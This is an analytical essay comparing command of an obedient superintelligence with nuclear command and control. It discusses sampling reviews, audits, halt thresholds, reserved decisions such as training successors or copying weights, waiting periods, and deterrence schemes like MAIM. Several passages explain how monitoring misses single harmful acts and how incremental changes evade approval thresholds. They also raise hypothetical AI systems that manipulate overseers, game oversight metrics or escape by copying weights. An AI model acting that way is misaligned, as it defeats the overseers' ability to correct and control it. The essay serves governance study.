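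AI developers still rely on people in their own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating parts of the work, but that people remained involved and there was no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

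That figure is weak evidence of control, because it may mainly reflect what the AI could not do alone. If so, it will fall as the AI improves, without anyone deciding to remove the engineers. A company could instead require a person to approve every change, but human review would limit how fast the work could go. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) already describes review as the next bottleneck in programming.

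### What command becomes

A commander who cannot approve each act has to give instructions in advance and check the results afterwards. Emergency nuclear instructions apply when communications fail, but a superintelligence would work under standing instructions all the time, even when its commander could be reached. The order of July 1945 covered two atomic bombings before Truman stopped a third. An instruction to keep electricity cheap and reliable might cover millions of acts before anyone reconsidered it, and it would not specify whether the system could outbid a hospital for fuel.

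Limits can contain the damage from a badly written instruction. The commander or a law could restrict how much money the system spends, how many copies of it run and which networks they can reach. Separate computers could enforce these limits without evaluating the system's reasons for trying to exceed them.

People can also inspect a random sample of the acts. The table shows how well this works if 1,000 reviewers check one act in 300 and always recognise a harmful one.

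| Harmful acts in a day | Chance that the reviewers see at least one |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

Reviewing a sample of actions is a good way to find repeated harmful acts, but it is very likely to miss a single one. Controlling a nuclear force this way would be intolerable because one unauthorised launch is enough for a disaster. Sampling also usually finds an act after it has happened, which is acceptable for a wrong payment but not for a released virus.

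An audit can examine what a superintelligence's acts have achieved together, if the auditor gets enough access and can report what it finds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard this is. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access, but Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from the published assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose the removal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so access did not settle everything. A legislature overseeing a superintelligence would need an auditor who could show it the full evidence in private.

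If an audit or a sample reveals something seriously wrong, someone has to be able to halt the system. In this example, the 100,000 copies would complete another 6 million acts while people spent an hour discussing whether to stop them.

### The always/never dilemma when the system is running

A missile crew that receives no order does nothing, which is almost always right in peacetime, but a superintelligence keeps working without new orders. Its overseers therefore face the always/never dilemma in reverse. It must always stop when they properly order it to, and never because of a fault, a forged message or an enemy's interference.

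The order to stop is the closest counterpart to an emergency action message, because the overseers would rarely send it, it would have to arrive even if some communications had failed, and nobody else should be able to forge it. Authentication codes, spare transmitters and regular drills would be useful for such an order but of little use for supervising the system's daily work.

A halt also has a cost every time. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm the system would do if it kept running during an investigation, and C the cost of halting it for that time. Halting is worthwhile if

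p × H > C

Suppose a faulty system would do $1 billion of damage in an hour, and stopping it for an hour costs $10 million. Overseers should then stop it if the chance of a real fault is above 1%. If only one alarm in 200 is real, they should let the system run, though they will lose $1 billion when the real one comes. If a safe pause cost only $1 million, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, and they should stop the system at every such alarm.

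Making a halt less disruptive makes it easier for a superintelligence's overseers to choose caution, just as survivable submarines let a president wait because the force will still exist tomorrow. But the disruption will tend to grow as more hospitals, factories and government offices come to depend on the system. Unless these institutions keep other ways of working, the overseers will need stronger evidence of danger each year before a halt seems worthwhile.

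A developer that holds back loses ground to its competitors even before a model exists. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

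The delay may have given everyone else little extra time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown, and says the model behind this estimate probably understates the effect a little. Amodei runs a company in the race and has a reason to stress the harm a delay does. Both could be right, since six weeks can matter a great deal to a company even if the delay makes very little difference to the world.

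### Acts that still resemble a launch

Overseers might not need to approve everything a superintelligence does. A few of the acts it could take, or that people could take with it, are rare and grave enough to treat like a launch. A law or charter could designate these as reserved decisions, which the system may not take without approval from named humans.

| Act | What could reveal it | Whether anyone could reverse it |
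|---|---|---|
| Training a successor | Heavy use of chips and electricity | Yes, unless the successor escapes or people come to depend on it |
| Changing whom the system obeys | A change to its instructions or weights | Perhaps not, because the new commander could refuse |
| Giving it weapons | A new connection to a weapons network | Yes, until it uses them |
| Copying it to computers outside its owner's control | The transfer of a very large file | No, once the copy is out of reach |
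| Shutting it down | Its work stops | Usually, though the interruption may do lasting damage |

If 50 decisions a year needed a board's approval, the board could spend about a week on each, far longer than an American president would have to respond to a missile warning. This is the strongest argument for applying nuclear methods to a superintelligence. Two-person rules, split keys and formal votes would apply to those few decisions, and the superintelligence would do everything else under standing instructions.

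*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes such a board for a hypothetical American government project. Congress would give it legal power over the project, and its members would be civilians with technical expertise. A supermajority would have to approve a model at four points: before its main training, before the further training that refines it, before the project uses it internally, and before it gets access to more systems, data or computing power. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new test.

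At each of the four points, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use. If it could not, the project would stop there. This reverses the burden of proof in a missile squadron, where officers may presume that a properly transmitted order is legal. According to the paper, nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so its rules would probably force pauses.

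Stopping a training run would be much easier than starting one. Any staff member could order a halt, but longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people and eventually the board. A duty officer would carry out the order and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The president could also order a halt.

None of the board's four checkpoints is specifically about whom the system obeys. The paper sets aside the wider problem of concentrated power, and under its proposal the board would judge technical safety rather than how the government uses the AI. A president might therefore not need the board's approval to make the system obey the president alone. For a study of command, this is the most serious gap in the design, but a fifth checkpoint on whom the system obeys would easily fill it.

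Amodei's proposal is simpler. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent AI models from building their own successors in a chain that no human directs or understands.

A waiting period has an advantage over a board because it takes no expertise to administer. It gives testers time to examine a model before the model changes the next one, and a leader in a hurry cannot shorten it by winning an argument. But unless the agency extends it, the period ends even if the testers have not found what they were looking for. The company can also use the model for other work in the meantime.

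Lifland welcomes the proposal but wants a longer wait. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are median estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

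Anthropic has promised a 14-day version of such a wait as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scornful of the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, in which case six 14-day waits would add 84 days. But Lifland considers the promise useful practice.

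### Who decides that an act is reserved

The promise's scope also depends on how its terms are defined. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". As the promise stands, Anthropic decides which models and research fit those descriptions. The second description can be hard to apply, because teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more capable.

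A commander who decides which acts require permission can avoid the requirement by reclassifying an act. The Markey–Lieu bill has this weakness, because the president alone would decide what counted as first use. The people who define reserved decisions for a superintelligence should therefore not answer to its commander.

The judgement would still be hard if someone outside the company made it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* concedes that no clear line separates technical safety from strategy, and that fear of falling behind a rival could affect how much risk a board accepts. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases through a defined process that avoids arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather give the government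 this power than trust the companies.

The system could flag its own reserved acts, since it might understand their consequences better than anyone else. Claude Code already does something similar. It stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and about 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. But an obedient superintelligence would use whatever definition of a reserved act its commander gave it, so flagging would help prevent accidents but would not restrain the commander.

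A separate AI classifier could cause trouble even if it were rarely wrong. Suppose it sorted the 144 million daily acts, missed 1% of the 1.15 million irreversible ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. About 11,500 irreversible acts a day would go ahead without review, and 1.4 million false flags would more than double the reviewers' work. Anthropic used Claude to classify actions in its study and could not always tell whether they were real. Some apparent financial trades may have been simulations, and Anthropic believed many apparent data thefts were tests.

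Physical gates avoid the need for some of these judgements. Like a coded lock on a warhead, the computers holding a model's weights could reject any change that lacked the required signatures, whatever its purpose. This would work well for controlling changes to whom the system obeys, copying of its weights and its connection to a weapons network. It would sometimes block harmless changes, but these acts are rare enough that the inconvenience would be tolerable.

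### When small acts add up to a large one

Requiring authorization is harder for training a successor, because a system can improve its successors in many small steps. Amodei acknowledges that using AI to improve AI covers a broad range of activities. Anthropic and other companies have used models for years for routine tasks such as making calculations on chips more efficient and writing code to filter data. A model that builds its successor alone is at the far end of the range. Amodei wants a principled line between the two.

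Suppose the line requires approval for any change that makes training more than 5% more efficient. A system that finds a 1% improvement every day never needs approval. But the improvements multiply, and 1.01⁷⁰ is about 2, so training is twice as efficient after 70 days and ten times as efficient after 232.

The obvious fix is to count the total improvement since the last approval. Five improvements of 1% would then pass the 5% mark, and the board would have to meet every five days. If the system found 30 improvements a day, it would have to meet six times a day. With a fast enough system, a rare decision would become routine, and the board would be as short of time as the reviewers.

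Google's experience suggests that the change may be gradual. In October it reported no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described AI's help in improving its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements may be true, since AI can contribute a lot without making the whole process much faster. But neither describes a single act that a board could have approved or refused.

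The same thing could happen outside research. Suppose a government lets a superintelligence fill 5,000 official posts, and half of the qualified applicants support the commander. The commander tells the system to favour supporters slightly, and they get 60% of the posts. Each appointment looks reasonable. A reviewer who checked one appointment in 300 would see about 17, perhaps ten of them supporters, which could easily happen by chance. Across all 5,000 posts, there would be about 3,000 supporters. Fair selection would produce about 2,500, and the total would almost always be within 100 or so of that.

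Auditors therefore need complete records and running totals as well as samples. Anthropic could not have audited its customers' agents this way, because it could not reliably link their separate requests and had to study each action in isolation. It would have had difficulty detecting someone who divided a plan among thousands of requests. Auditors also have to know which totals to keep, and a commander could use a superintelligence to look for one they had missed.

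Limiting total activity can help even when nobody spots a pattern in the individual actions. Lifland's group favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research over blocking models when they reach particular capabilities. A cap applies to a thousand small experiments as well as to one large one. Someone still has to separate AI research from other computing, but inspectors can at least measure how many chips a company has and how heavily it uses them.

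Combining several of these methods may protect less than it appears to. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) compares a superintelligence that holds limited governing authority with institutions such as central banks. When an institution is only somewhat more capable than its overseers, they can hold it to account, contest its decisions and correct it, and these checks work fairly independently. The checks begin to fail together when the gap is enormous, because they all depend on people understanding what the institution is doing. An obedient superintelligence would hold no authority of its own, but reviewers, auditors and board members would all have the same difficulty following its work.

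Rost also argues that the power to override such a system must belong to identifiable human institutions, and that using it must not require abilities those institutions lack. Institutions can check a clock, a chip count or a signature on a change to the weights, but a board may be unable to judge a safety case for a system far more capable than its members.

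## How a superintelligence differs from a weapon in its commander's hands

Even if people could review every act of a superintelligence, commanding it would be very different from commanding a nuclear arsenal. The commander would have reasons to use it every day, would probably depend on its advice, and might have less to fear from foreign rivals.

### Everyday usefulness

In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the American military's chief purpose had been to win wars and from then on must be to avert them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay on how far AI resembles the bomb, quotes the remark. On Brodie's view, a president with thousands of nuclear weapons can count it as success never to use one.

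Nuclear weapons are also of almost no help in domestic politics. In January 1974, while fighting to stay in office, Richard Nixon ordered the Pentagon to prepare a wider range of nuclear options. Nothing in the war plan could help him with a congressional investigation, and he resigned less than seven months later.

An obedient superintelligence could have helped him a great deal, sometimes legally. It could have found the weak points in the evidence against him, predicted which senators were wavering, and written a different appeal to each voter. It could have searched his opponents' private records for embarrassing material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI-driven surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable, but a leader could gain a lot from a superintelligence without going that far.

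Suppose a leader faces a serious challenge every four years and has a 50% chance of losing each one. The leader has about a 3% chance of surviving five in a row. If a superintelligence cut the chance of losing each challenge to 5%, the chance of surviving all five would rise to about 77%. The advantage also sustains itself, because a leader who stays in office keeps control of the system. A term limit would end the advantage, unless the leader used the system to get the limit repealed.

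Nuclear weapons have some everyday use because leaders can make threats with them, but a threat works only if its target thinks the leader might carry it out. According to *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005), Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted smaller strike options partly to make their threats more believable. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans had too little at stake to risk a nuclear exchange. Voters would be even less likely to believe a president who threatened to bomb them, whereas a superintelligence could help its commander win domestic political arguments, such as one over a school budget.

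A better reply is that more people get access to a technology that is generally useful. Only governments and terrorists want warheads, but hospitals, companies and opposition parties would all want a superintelligence, and a commander who kept it from them would give up much of its economic value. A forum post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, argues that powerful AI abilities spread quickly to competitors and eventually to models that anyone can download. It also warns that this spread reduces the number of people needed to disrupt a government. Wide access could therefore weaken an entrenched leader, but it could also help people trying to overthrow an elected one.

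Access may also be unequal. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), in June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. There were good reasons for these restrictions, but a commander could use the same method to give everyone access to a superintelligence while reserving its full abilities for a few.

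Slow adoption may help legislators more than access does. The Modern War Institute cites work by Jeffrey Ding suggesting that general technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread through an economy. If a superintelligence spread that slowly, legislators might notice the commander's growing advantage while they could still limit it.

### The planners' menu

Unlike a warhead, the people who plan its use advise the president, and their plans have narrowed what presidents could choose. On 27 January 1969, a week after taking office, Nixon went to the Pentagon for a briefing on the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American nuclear war plan. The plan offered five main options against the Soviet Union and other communist countries. In 1971 the smallest of these used about 3,200 weapons and the largest about 4,200. A president could leave out certain targets or whole countries,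 but could not choose a small strike from the plan.

Nixon and Kissinger found the options in the nuclear war plan not credible as threats and unusable in a crisis, but changing them took about seven years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in 1969 that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. When Kissinger visited Strategic Air Command in March 1970 to learn more, its commander cabled Washington that certain aspects "were deliberately not gone into". In January 1973 one of Kissinger's staff described nuclear policy as an issue that had been out of the president's control for too long. Nixon signed the order for limited options a year later, and the revised plan took effect in early 1976, after he had left office.

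The planners had some good reasons for resisting. A Pentagon study found that American command centres were too vulnerable and too limited to direct a long, restrained nuclear war, and several officials doubted that a limited war would stay limited. Still, although Nixon had sole authority to order any strike, in practice he could quickly order only those that other people had prepared. Some defaults lasted much longer, and records posted by the National Security Archive (2019) show that successive administrations kept the option of launching promptly despite criticism from insiders.

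A superintelligence could have drafted limited nuclear options in an afternoon, so its commander would have plenty of plans. The risk is that the commander would depend on it alone for the facts, the options and the forecasts of their outcomes.

Counting yes-or-no choices gives a rough measure of an adviser's influence. Picking one plan out of 1,000 takes about ten such choices, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An adviser who cuts the list to five has made the equivalent of 7.6 choices, or more than three-quarters of the decision by this measure, and leaves the commander 2.3. The measure overstates the adviser's influence if most of the 1,000 plans were hopeless, but the commander would usually have to take the adviser's word for that.

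Even an obedient system that answered every question truthfully could steer the commander's decision, because it would have to select a few facts from the thousands that mattered. The commander could order it to argue against its own recommendation, which would help, but the commander would then be choosing between two arguments written by the same system.

Good advice could also prevent disasters. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that advanced AI might be less prone than people to the emotions and errors that lead to war by miscalculation, but they worry that leaders in a crisis would rely on it too heavily. They cite a 2026 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues on AI systems that are more persuasive than human experts. A commander might struggle to tell whether a recommendation was convincing because it was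 right or because the system argued well.

Kissinger could challenge the planners because he had other experts to ask. Laurence Lynn, a member of his staff, criticised the Joint Chiefs' report. The Air Force and the RAND Corporation had studied smaller strikes. Officials at the CIA and the State Department challenged Kissinger's belief that such strikes would stay small. None of these people was vastly more capable than the others, so each could find mistakes in the others' work.

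### When overseers cannot judge for themselves

This kind of check may fail with a superintelligence because, as Rost argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, checks that all depend on human understanding fail together once people can no longer follow the work. The argument is about an AI with governing authority, but most of it also applies to an AI adviser.

A central bank publishes its reasoning, and its officials testify. Even if they explain their decisions badly, politicians can still replace the bank's leaders when inflation stays too high. But if legislators and their economists could no longer judge the bank's performance, they would learn little from its published reasoning, could not check its officials' testimony, and would not know when to penalize the bank.

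Adding more checks would not solve this. Suppose three independent checks each catch 70% of the bad decisions that the overseers understand and none of the others. If the overseers understand every decision, only 2.7% of the bad ones get past all three checks. If they understand only half of the bad ones, about 51% get through, and a fourth check would lower that figure only to about 50%.

Overseers could try to judge a superintelligence by its results alone, as citizens judge a government whose economics they do not understand. Rost objects that the system might know better than its overseers how to influence the measures they use. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those measures still tracked what people cared about.

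Rost considers an objection to the whole argument: the standards come from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can follow and contest what their governors do, so a system beyond human understanding seems bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, including central banks and the European Commission, so not everything fails them.

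That answer is reasonable, but the argument is still circular in another way. Rost calls a capability gap "radical" when it is large enough to degrade the checks that work for existing institutions, so a radical gap degrades those checks by definition. The argument also makes two substantive claims. The first is that the checks would fail together, and their shared need for understanding supports this. The second is that a superintelligence would open such a gap, and whether it would depends on the task.

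People can check some answers they could never have found themselves. Finding the factors of a very large number may be beyond any human, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them to check the result. An engineer can test a new pump without understanding how an AI designed it. A forecast that a rival will back down if threatened is much harder to check, because acting on it changes what happens and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Many of a commander's gravest decisions depend on forecasts like this.

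When an adviser is not much more capable than the person it advises, that person can still make the decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime, with warnings about its limits, but did not let the estimate determine the sentence. Judges could form their own view of the offender. A commander who could not independently assess a superintelligence's advice would have to follow it or reject it without knowing whether it was wrong, and after a long run of good advice, rejecting it would look irresponsible.

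Rost's paper notes that legislators cannot punish or replace an AI as they can a central banker. This problem is easier to solve if a superintelligence is obedient, because it then has a human commander whom legislators can dismiss. Voters can also remove a leader because prices have risen, without understanding the advice the leader followed.

Obedience would make the gap in ability between people and a superintelligence a worse problem, because the gap would also separate the president from Congress. Nuclear warheads don't make a president any better at answering a senator's questions, but a president with a superintelligence could arrive at a hearing with a persuasive answer to every likely question and a prediction of how each senator would react.

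Congress would have a better chance if it had its own superintelligence. Rost considers only a single system but suggests that several with different aims might check one another. This seems the most promising solution, but the second system would have to be about as capable as the first and, like any second source of advice, come from a different developer.

### Rivals who could retaliate

The strongest restraint on nuclear commanders has been the threat of foreign retaliation. A US president who attacked Russia would expect its surviving weapons to destroy American cities. Rivals would restrain the commander of a superintelligence only if they could prevent the commander's country from gaining a decisive lead or still deter it once it had one.

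Hendrycks and colleagues propose preventing such a lead by threatening sabotage. They call this plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Rivals might begin with spying and covert interference, then move to cyberattacks and, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. One trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help.

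In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics partly by admitting that the nuclear comparison is loose. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens action before a superintelligence exists. They think this makes some objections irrelevant, such as the difficulty of proving who carried out the sabotage. The difference also means that MAIM barely addresses how to restrain a commander who already has a superintelligence, whereas nuclear deterrence applies to commanders who already have nuclear weapons.

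Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a country that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Let S be the chance that sabotage succeeds, V the value of winning the race, and K any extra penalty for being caught trying. If giving up is worth nothing, racing pays when

(1 − S) × V > S × K

If the penalty K is zero, a state can expect to gain from racing unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works nine times out of ten, the penalty must be at least a ninth of the prize to deter racing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

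The threat also works only if rivals notice in time. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a key assumption of such plans is that states can monitor AI progress and interrupt it before it produces systems smarter than people. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but even then some senior officials did not believe the American monopoly was over. Modern War Institute expects no equivalent of those filters for detecting a superintelligence. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI paper, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are for months or years.

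Even a state that noticed a rival nearing superintelligence might not act. The blogger thezvi argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that deterrence would require everyone to know that their rivals took superintelligence seriously and would escalate to stop it. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they think either might risk war, as the United States did over Cuba, if it expected the rival to gain a decisive advantage.

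Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect a deterrence regime to be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving. They also ask whether such a regime would concentrate power and make it easier for a small group to take over.

If a country gained the lead, its rivals would still have nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib think these might survive a superintelligence, because submarines are hard to find in a noisy ocean and the weapons are not connected to networks that hackers could reach. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to disarm an opponent. AI could also help hide submarines, for example by running underwater drones that imitate them.

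Rivals might protect their nuclear deterrents in dangerous ways. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country afraid of AI-guided assassination could pass launch authority down to more people, or build a system that launches automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. One country's superintelligence could therefore push others back towards the kind of predelegation that American presidents spent decades withdrawing.

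A surviving arsenal would only partly restrain a superintelligence's commander. It would probably deter an invasion of a nuclear-armed country. It would not prevent the commander from winning proxy wars, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. It would protect the commander's own citizens even less, since a foreign government is unlikely to risk its cities over an election rigged by a rival's leader.

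The best remaining hope is that no country's lead would last, but a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI did the research. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, partly because the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Spies might narrow the gap further. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the ordinary rate.

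### Which nuclear lessons this weakens

A superintelligence would be useful every day, which weakens the lesson from nuclear command that a country can tolerate one person having sole authority. American presidents have had sole authority over nuclear weapons for decades without ordering a launch, and it has not kept any of them in office. The commander of a superintelligence would exercise authority constantly and could use it to stay in command.

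Adding a second decision-maker or allowing more time is less useful if the people deciding depend on the system's advice. An attorney general who had to certify an order would be a weak independent check if the legal opinion behind the certification came from the same system that recommended the order. An extra week would help only if someone could use it to check the advice in another way.

Nuclear states could leave so much to one leader partly because that leader had reason to fear retaliation. A country with a commanding lead in superintelligence would face weaker restraint from rivals, so copying the nuclear states' loose limits on their leaders would be riskier. It might need domestic checks to provide much of the restraint that nuclear states get from their rivals.
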